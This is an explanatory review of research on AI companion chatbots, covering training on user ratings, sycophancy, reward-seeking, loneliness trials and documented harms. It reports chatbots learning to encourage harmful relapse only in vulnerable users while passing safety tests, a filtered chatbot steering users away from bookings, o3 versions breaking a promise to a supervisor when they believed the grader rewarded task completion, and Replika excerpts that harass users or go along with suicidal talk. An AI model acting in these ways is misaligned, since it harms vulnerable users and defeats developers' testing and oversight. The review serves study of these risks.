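In the last setting, users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a pleasant experience, which raised the ratings they gave later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic.

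The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the chatbot could find it only by chance and its safety training discouraged such behaviour. Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed the same problems.

### Picking out the vulnerable

Most people would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. Each user had a short background description, which implied either that they were gullible and over-dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions.

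When only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot still learned to encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Being rare doesn't protect vulnerable users if the chatbot can identify them. Suppose that harmful encouragement raises the average rating by *g* among vulnerable users and lowers it by *l* among the rest. If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, encouragement would raise the overall average only when 0.02*g* was greater than 0.98*l*, so *g* would have to be more than 49 times *l*. But a chatbot that can tell vulnerable users from the rest can avoid the loss by encouraging only them, which raises the overall average whenever *g* is above zero.

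The result also held when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible but differed in other ways, so any clue that correlated with the ratings would be enough. A companion that remembers months of conversation has far more clues than a few lines of background provide.

This targeting also makes the problem hard to find, because the chatbot treats a tester who asks ordinary questions like an ordinary user and behaves well. The researchers ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on their most harmful chatbots, which often scored no worse than the original model. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, any difference in scores disappeared.

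The researchers also had one of the trained chatbots write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the chatbot nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when this meant misreading what the user had said. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't show whether the chatbot was deceiving anyone on purpose. But the result suggests that asking a chatbot to explain itself would be a poor way to catch the problem.

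### Two remedies that didn't work well

The researchers mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, check the conversations and remove any in which the chatbot behaved harmfully, so that training would not reward them. They tried several versions, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful replies, but the chatbot still became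 harmful by learning from the borderline ones that got through.

In the booking setting, filtering backfired. It stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but users would eventually have discovered those lies themselves. The chatbot instead learned to steer people away from booking at all, which the filter was unlikely to catch and users were unlikely to notice.

### The objection that the users were simulated

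The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers had set up to give harmful replies good ratings. The results therefore show how such ratings affect a system during training, but not how often real people give them.

Williams and colleagues reply that at least a small minority of users could plausibly give such ratings, and that the 2% result means a small minority is enough. People like to hear that they are right, they rate a conversation before they see its consequences, and they can't see everything a chatbot does. The researchers also say that repeatedly releasing such chatbots to real users would be very costly and possibly unethical. They cite a study by Wen and others in which reinforcement learning made models better at misleading real human raters about whether an answer was correct. They argue that raters should be harder to manipulate than users because the model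 knows nothing about the individual rater.

This is a good answer to the claim that the experiments are irrelevant, but it leaves some gaps. The 2% result comes from simulated users, whose vulnerability was consistent and easy to infer. Real ratings are noisier, and most people never give one. The simulated conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten exchanges, but the training became too unstable to produce more harm, so they have no evidence about manipulation that builds up over a long relationship, which is the case that matters most for companions.

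### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A few months later, a milder version of this happened with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the episode.

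OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI had good reason to add it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company thinks the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says users' ratings can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift towards such replies. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also seems to have made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

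Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users with early access seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

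By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, reproduces a passage from the company's first statement, in which OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback". What people like in the moment can differ from what they are glad of later.

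This is the best-documented case of a widely used chatbot becoming worse because its developer tried to please its users, but the only account comes from the company, which worded it cautiously. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in isolation, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up data from the rest. The ratings probably contributed, but how much is unknown outside the company and perhaps inside it too.

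The early user test failed because it measured whether users liked the model, and the model had become better at being liked. A test that uses the same kind of signal as the training can't show that the signal is wrong.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers have usually attributed sycophancy to training on people's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on every copy, measuring whether the model dropped a correct answer when the user objected, whether it took the user's side on matters of opinion, and whether its advice protected the user's self-image.

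The models were already sycophantic before preference training. After the previous stage, fine-tuning on example replies, their sycophancy scores were at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The large increase in flattering advice came during the earlier fine-tuning, which raised scores by 27 to 35 points.

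Developers choose those examples, so Yang and colleagues place more of the responsibility on them and less on users' tastes. One of their results fits neither explanation well. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% after preference training had finished, during a stage that rewards correct answers to checkable problems and in which nobody rated how polite the model was.

These findings are compatible with OpenAI's account, though none of the three open models is a companion and the study didn't test training on live users' ratings. A plausible explanation for both is that chatbots already tend to flatter before they are trained on users' ratings, and that later training can weaken or strengthen this tendency. In that case, a company that stopped using engagement data would still have a fairly sycophantic model.

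### How sycophantic current models are

In March 2026 Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published a comparison of 11 models with human advisers in *Science*. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the research, reports that the human advisers sided with the person asking for advice 39% of the time, and the models did so about 49 percentage points more often. Lee points out that the "49% more often" in some English-language coverage doesn't fit the figures for individual models, one of which reached 94%. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be at fault.

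The Stanford group then ran experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that chatbot more and were keener to use it again, so a company that trained on their ratings would reward the version that made them worse at settling a quarrel.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found less to worry about. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, among people who started with opposite leanings, those who consulted the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together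 than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand, 82% expected the opposite. The participants seem to have picked up useful information and discounted the flattery.

When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic than it already was, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. There was also weak evidence that they were a little less willing to use it again. This may not contradict the Stanford result because, as Conlon and Schwardmann note, the Stanford experiment compared a sycophantic chatbot with one instructed not to be sycophantic. People may prefer agreement to criticism without wanting more agreement than today's chatbots already provide. If so, users' ratings would push a chatbot towards flattery only up to a certain level. It is unclear whether this holds for someone in love with a companion, since nobody in the study was attached to the chatbot and the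 decisions were mostly about money.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether sycophancy is growing. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend over time. Another Stanford study, which Губайловский describes in the Russian magazine article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, tracked known weaknesses in language models across successive generations. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that got worse. The answer may depend on the test, since a model can become more balanced about investments while becoming more likely to tell people they handled an argument well.

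### Models that learn what their grader wants

The chatbots in Williams and Carroll's experiments learned habits that pleased users. A more capable model might instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-seeking. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model in training or a test afterwards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that tries to follow their intentions.

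The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. The researchers then compared the copies' behaviour. In their summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the result as a "grader gap":

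gap = (rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and the developer doesn't) − (rate when the developer wants it and the grader doesn't)

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capability-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it couldn't complete its task without the tool. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap between them grew from 16 to 78 points.

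In a more conversational example, which the researchers admit they picked because it was striking, a user asked for a random odd number. A stray line of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

A companion that behaved like this would be kind or honest when it believed its score depended on being so, and would tend to do well in safety tests. But the evidence comes from coding and office tasks, and from versions of models that no company had released. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training, but rely on simpler habits of pleasing people in ordinary chat.

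The trend also may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3 by comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and found no effect. This was a training-course project on one model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

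Varied training might explain the difference. A trick that works in one kind of task is useless in the others, whereas learning what the grader rewards helps in all of them. *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a simplified mathematical model, therefore proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since developed a framework for quantifying such arguments. The framework, introduced in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), measures the pressures that make a given trait more or less common during training.

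If the hypothesis about variety is right, a companion trained only on conversation should be less likely to reason about its reward model than a general-purpose assistant trained on thousands of kinds of tasks. It could still learn to encourage a relapse without that reasoning, as the small Llama model did.

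## Do companions leave people better or worse off?

A chatbot trained on its users' approval can harm some of them, but the typical user may fare differently. Researchers have studied the effects on users by running randomised trials, which assign people by chance to a chatbot or to something else, and by following existing users over time. They most often measure loneliness, the unpleasant feeling of having less social connection than one wants. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, people became less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot, while in a 2026 trial they became less lonely when they gave chatbots up.

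### Relief after a conversation

People tend to feel less lonely just after talking to a companion, as De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In one experiment, participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending 15 minutes on one of several activities, including talking to a companion. The companion, an early version of the Jessie chatbot used in the later farewell experiments, ran on GPT-3.

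| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The fall after YouTube could easily be due to chance. With so few people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference between the companion and a human stranger. The groups were small partly because about half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check. The researchers think the check's question was confusing, and they got the same results when they included those people.

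A longer experiment compared 314 people who completed a week of daily 15-minute conversations with a companion to 362 who only reported their loneliness once a day. Loneliness fell during a conversation from 36.6 to 30.7 on average, about 5.5 points below the control group's level. But the control group also became less lonely over the week, at least as fast as the people with a companion. The companion seems to have given people about the same temporary relief each day, with no clear sign that the relief built up. The control group's task took less than a minute and a half, so the experiment didn't test whether another pleasant way to spend 15 minutes would have worked as well.

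How much a chatbot relieved loneliness depended a good deal on its manner. In an experiment with 1,381 people, a caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a formal assistant by 2.1. A chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no difference. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant, and this gap statistically explained much of the difference in relief. The assistant was instructed to avoid emotional replies, so it was colder than ChatGPT and similar products are now. The experiment is therefore evidence that warmth helps, but it doesn't show that dedicated companions work better than general-purpose assistants.

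Asking people about loneliness twice in 20 minutes might also lead them to report the improvement they think the researchers want. So in a final experiment with 713 people, De Freitas and colleagues asked only once, after the conversation. People who had talked to the companion still scored about 11 points lower on loneliness than those who had talked to the restricted chatbot.

### Two or three weeks of conversation

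Trials that measured lasting changes found much smaller effects. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, they found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships.

That doesn't rule out a small benefit. Such effects are usually measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people in a group differ from one another. If the two groups were about equal in size, this trial would miss an effect smaller than roughly 0.3 standard deviations more than half the time. The relief in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment was only about 0.2 standard deviations.

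Replika did seem to affect some people more than others. Those who most wanted company at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their relationships with family and friends. The study's main measure ignored whether people thought the effect was good or bad, so we can infer who is likely to be affected but not whether they benefit.

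In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a supportive chatbot, text a randomly chosen fellow student, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

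A fellow student might have lunch with you or introduce you to other people, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the 15-minute experiment, in which a stranger and a companion did about equally well. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), makes a similar point about wider social networks. It also notes two weaknesses in the comparison. The human partners had met briefly face to face before they started texting, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

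### A trial of warmer and colder chatbots

The largest of these trials tested how a chatbot's warmth affects people. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with one of five levels of relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

To set the level, the researchers used a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and recalculates them in a series of layers before it picks the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add partway through:

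*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is the model's own list of numbers at one layer, *v* is the steering vector, and *λ* sets the vector's strength. The researchers trained *v* on about 16,000 pairs of warm and formal replies, so that adding it made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made formal ones more likely. Each of the five groups had a chatbot with a different value of *λ*: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 the chatbot was cold and businesslike, at 0 it was the ordinary model, and at 1 it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a strong interest in the user.

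Written instructions can also make a chatbot warmer, but users can override them. In one test, simulated users asked chatbots to change their manner, for instance by talking like a close friend. Chatbots following written instructions shifted by around four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model barely changed.

The vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. In tests at settings slightly beyond those in the trial, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the cold end to 89% at the warm end. People with a warm chatbot therefore probably got more flattery too, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

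The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics, with a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier sessions. Of the 1,996 people who started, 1,820 reached the final session, an unusually high rate for a month-long study. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within each.

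### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but in severe addictions people may keep craving a drug that they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting mainly by asking people at the end of each week how much they agreed that they felt sad the conversations were over.

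In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots (*λ* above zero) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Slightly more than half of the change came from rising ratings of the cold chatbots (0.19 points per session), and the rest came from falling ratings of the warm ones (0.17 points per session). People found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

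A developer who trained a chatbot on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people prefer warmth in the long run.

By contrast, sadness at parting was 6 points higher with warm chatbots than with cold ones, and rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, slightly faster with the warm ones. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. But most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect the end of an enjoyable month more than a steadily growing attachment.

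The researchers also looked for a sign of attachment that didn't depend on questionnaires. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye. Although this took extra time for no extra pay, 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Warm chatbots didn't get more goodbyes than cold ones overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

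Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of warmth (*λ* = 0.5). People liked the warmest version less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. They estimate that the typical language model released in 2025 had a *λ* of about 0.28, already fairly close to the peak. A company that wanted users to become attached would have no reason to make its chatbot as affectionate as possible, so a reviewer might not find its product especially clingy.

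Using a warm chatbot for a month, rather than a cold one, also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. If a product creates some of its own demand, rising use is poor evidence that it meets a need people already had.

### One person in 23

For each participant, the researchers estimated whether liking and wanting the chatbot had risen or fallen over the month. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. 14% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues treat this last pattern as a sign that dependency is forming.

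The 23% figure on its own isn't evidence that companions make people dependent. It covers all five versions, including the cold ones, and counts people whose liking fell and sadness rose even slightly. Across the whole trial, 68% of people came to want the chatbot more and 41% came to like it less. If these changes had been unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown both (0.68 × 0.41), so the combination was less common than expected by chance.

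The better evidence is that the pattern was more common with warm chatbots. The researchers express this as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The pattern was about 4.3 percentage points (one in 23) more common with warm chatbots than with cold ones. The rates, calculated from the paper's odds ratio, were roughly 21% with cold chatbots and 25% with warm ones.

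The researchers also compared people who discussed their emotions with a warm chatbot with people who discussed politics with a cold one. The first group is closest to how people use a companion. For this comparison the number was 11, which is a difference of about 9 percentage points, or a rise from roughly 18% to 27%. This result is statistically stronger than the one for warmth alone, which only just passed a one-sided test (one that looks for an effect in one direction). The true number for warmth alone could be well above or below 23.

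"Harm" is also a strong word for a pattern in people's ratings. Nobody in the trial was diagnosed with an addiction, and the researchers didn't test whether people in this group neglected work, sleep or friends. If the effect holds outside the trial, though, even 4 percentage points would mean a lot of people for a product with millions of users.

### No measurable gain in health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Participants who used warm chatbots did no better on either score than those who used cold ones. For emotional health, the plausible effect of warm chatbots compared with cold ones ranged from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so the trial was large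 enough to rule out all but a very small difference.

People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, by about 2.5 points, but this boost shrank over the month. The boost resembles the short-lived relief in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments.

Talking about emotions didn't help either. Participants who did so for a month had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who talked about politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the emotional group was about the same and the politics group was slightly better off, so the gap doesn't show that the emotional conversations did harm. Discussing politics with a chatbot may do people some good, or the politics group may have differed from the start in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

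In the trial, warm chatbots made people more attached than cold ones did, but not healthier. These results don't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one, because the randomised comparison was between warm and cold chatbots, and a cold chatbot might also help or harm people.

It also changed how people thought about AI. Those with warm chatbots rated theirs about 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. They were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are actually conscious, though most participants still doubted it.

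### People who choose to talk more

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Neither the chatbot's mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

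However, people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four outcomes, whichever version they had. Critics of companions often emphasise this result, but the trial didn't randomly assign the amount of use. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or people having a lonely month may talk to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, as Guingrich and Graziano point out, so it can't show whether chatbots in general were good or bad for the participants.

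*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty over a longer period. It surveyed 1,182 Americans who already used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, and to be using it for companionship. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described their chatbot in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

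Sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing. The researchers attribute this mainly to displacement, meaning that time with the chatbot replaces time with other people. Their evidence is a chain of two correlations. Each additional standard deviation in intensity of use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time with people, and each additional standard deviation of in-person time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a tiny loss of wellbeing, about 0.02 standard deviations.

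The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey. They can't tell whether it fell after people started using Character.AI or was low all along. Someone whose friends had moved away would see people less often and might well chat more, which would produce the same data as if chatting had reduced in-person contact.

Almost two-thirds of the original users didn't take the second survey, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. The heaviest users and people with higher wellbeing were the least likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure, but the correction can't show what happened to the people who dropped out.

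### Giving chatbots up

One way around these problems is to randomly assign some existing AI users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the sites and checked for messages sent from other devices.

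The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their general wellbeing and mood didn't change measurably. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness remained among the people who answered a follow-up survey.

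Participants rarely used ChatGPT for companionship. 84% of them used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. When they couldn't use it, some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. A question to a colleague often turns into a conversation, and people who ask a chatbot instead lose that chance without noticing. About 8% of participants in the two-week group mentioned turning to other people, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

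Both groups knew what they had given up, and people who go without something for two weeks may expect to feel a benefit. The two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with less than $6 for the one-day group. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, as did 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this, but an effect of 0.10 is small enough for such differences to matter.

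### Why the studies disagree, and what holds up

Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers measure the effects. De Freitas and colleagues asked people minutes after a conversation and found relief. Researchers who looked for lasting change after two to four weeks mostly found none. Both results can be true, since a conversation can help briefly without causing lasting change. There is good evidence that companions bring brief relief, but not that they bring a lasting benefit.

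How much a companion helps also depends on what it is compared with. A companion does better than sitting alone and doing nothing, about as well as writing a sentence in a journal, and worse than texting a fellow student. The evidence that human contact works better comes from one trial of students, which needs repeating with people who have fewer potential friends nearby. That finding also may not help someone who has nobody to text.

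None of these trials selected people because they were lonely. Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments started at around 35 out of 100 for loneliness, which leaves limited room for improvement. An average effect near zero could also conceal large differences between people. A housebound widower might gain more from a companion than the average volunteer, and a teenager in crisis might come to much greater harm, as some of the deaths that have led to lawsuits suggest.

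Trials also give people a chatbot they didn't choose, whereas real users pick a character they like and may talk to it for hours. Trials could therefore understate both benefit and harm. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used companions talk once a week to a plain chatbot built for research. By the third week, participants' perceptions of it had moved close to their perceptions of their own companions. This suggests that a research setting can still reproduce some of the experience within weeks, at least for people who already use companions.

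Surveys and reviews have the opposite weakness, because people choose whether to use a companion and whether to talk about it. De Freitas and colleagues found that 89% of the Replika reviews mentioning loneliness were positive, but someone who felt no better after a week probably deleted the app without writing a review. Self-selection can also make companions look harmful, because unhappy people have more reason to seek one out, which could explain the poor wellbeing of heavy users that critics cite.

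In a large randomised trial with few dropouts, making a chatbot warmer increased users' attachment to it without measurably improving their health over a month. This is the best-supported finding about design. The evidence that chatbots displace human contact is weaker but worth taking seriously, because a randomised trial of assistants and a survey of companion users had similar results.

Nobody has yet paid a large group of committed Replika or Character.AI users to stop for a few months, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users. Such a trial would be hard to run, since the most attached users would be the least willing to take part and some might find the separation painful. Until someone runs one, claims that companions cure or cause loneliness go beyond the evidence.

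## What harms have been documented, and to whom?

Few trials are large enough to include many people who come to serious harm. Most of the evidence about these people comes from conversations that users posted online, lawsuits and a few company documents.

### Six kinds of harm

For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected posts from the largest Reddit forum for Replika users over the six years to March 2023. Screenshots in the posts provided 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users. Two researchers read a random 2,000 excerpts and wrote definitions of harmful behaviour, which GPT-4o then applied to the rest. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 29% of all the excerpts, and the researchers grouped this behaviour into six broad types.

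| Kind of harm | Share of harmful excerpts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Continuing a sexual advance after the user says stop |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Changing the subject when a parent says their daughter was bullied |
| False information | 18.7% | Claiming not to feel like an AI any more |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Calling the user a failure |
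| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Cheerfully encouraging a user who has hinted at suicide |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Implying that it has been watching the user |

Relational transgression means an AI companion breaking the rules people expect a friend or partner to keep. It includes controlling or manipulating the user and claiming to have cheated on them, but in about half the cases the companion simply disregarded what the user had said. This hurts mainly because the company presents the product as someone who cares.

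The researchers also sorted the chatbot's part in each harm by who started it and how directly the chatbot took part.

| | The chatbot takes part directly | The chatbot encourages it or lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **The chatbot starts it** | Perpetrator: it insults the user | Instigator: it brings up drugs and makes them sound appealing |
| **The user starts it** | Facilitator: it offers to help a user drink heavily | Enabler: it agrees when a user talks about dying |

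Zhang and colleagues hold developers most responsible when the chatbot is a perpetrator. They suggest that the company may be liable for failing to build adequate safeguards when the chatbot is a facilitator or enabler. Many of the lawsuits over deaths describe a user who brought up suicide and a chatbot that went along with it, so enabling may be the most dangerous of the four roles, even though it looks the most passive.

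### Why the excerpts can't give a rate

The 29% figure is the share of harmful conversations among those that Replika users chose to post, which tend to be the funny, touching or shocking ones. The researchers had no count of all conversations, so they could not calculate an overall rate. If 1% of all conversations were harmful and users were forty times as likely to post those as any others, harmful conversations would make up 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.99), or 29%, of the posts. Other harms could be underrepresented, since people may be too ashamed to share a conversation about suicide.

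Some users also provoked the behaviour. One popular game on the forum was to hand Replika a virtual knife or gun and see what it did.

The count of harmful excerpts is itself rather rough. The two researchers found harm in 454 of the 2,000 excerpts they read, or 23%, which implies that GPT-4o found it in about 30% of the others. The 2,000 were a random sample, so GPT-4o probably labeled excerpts harmful more readily than the researchers did. The count also includes potential harm, where nobody had reported being upset. The study is good evidence that a popular companion did all these things, some of them hundreds of times, but it can't show how often a typical user encountered them.

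### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), her statement to a US Senate subcommittee, she alleges that a chatbot acted as his romantic partner, engaged in sexual role-play and posed as a licensed psychotherapist. She says that when he confided suicidal thoughts, it never told him to talk to a human who could help. On his last night, he asked the chatbot what it would say if he could come home to it right then, and it asked him to come home.

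That exchange is hard to interpret, because a language model continuing a love story would probably reply in much the same way whether or not the user was in danger. This may explain the reply, but it is also a reason not to offer such a product to a 14-year-old who has talked about suicide.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling wasn't a finding about what happened. Courthouse News quotes her as saying she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech. It also reported, more broadly, that she had said language models are not speech, which would have removed the company's main defence. Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app. Character.AI said it looked forward to defending the case on its merits, according to Futurism.

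The company never had to do so. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed in principle to settle in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to KEYT. Together, the settled cases involved the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025).

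Garcia's case ended permanently on 15 October 2026, three days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. According to Moen's (2026) survey of the court records, *ai chatbot lawsuits*, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by late October.

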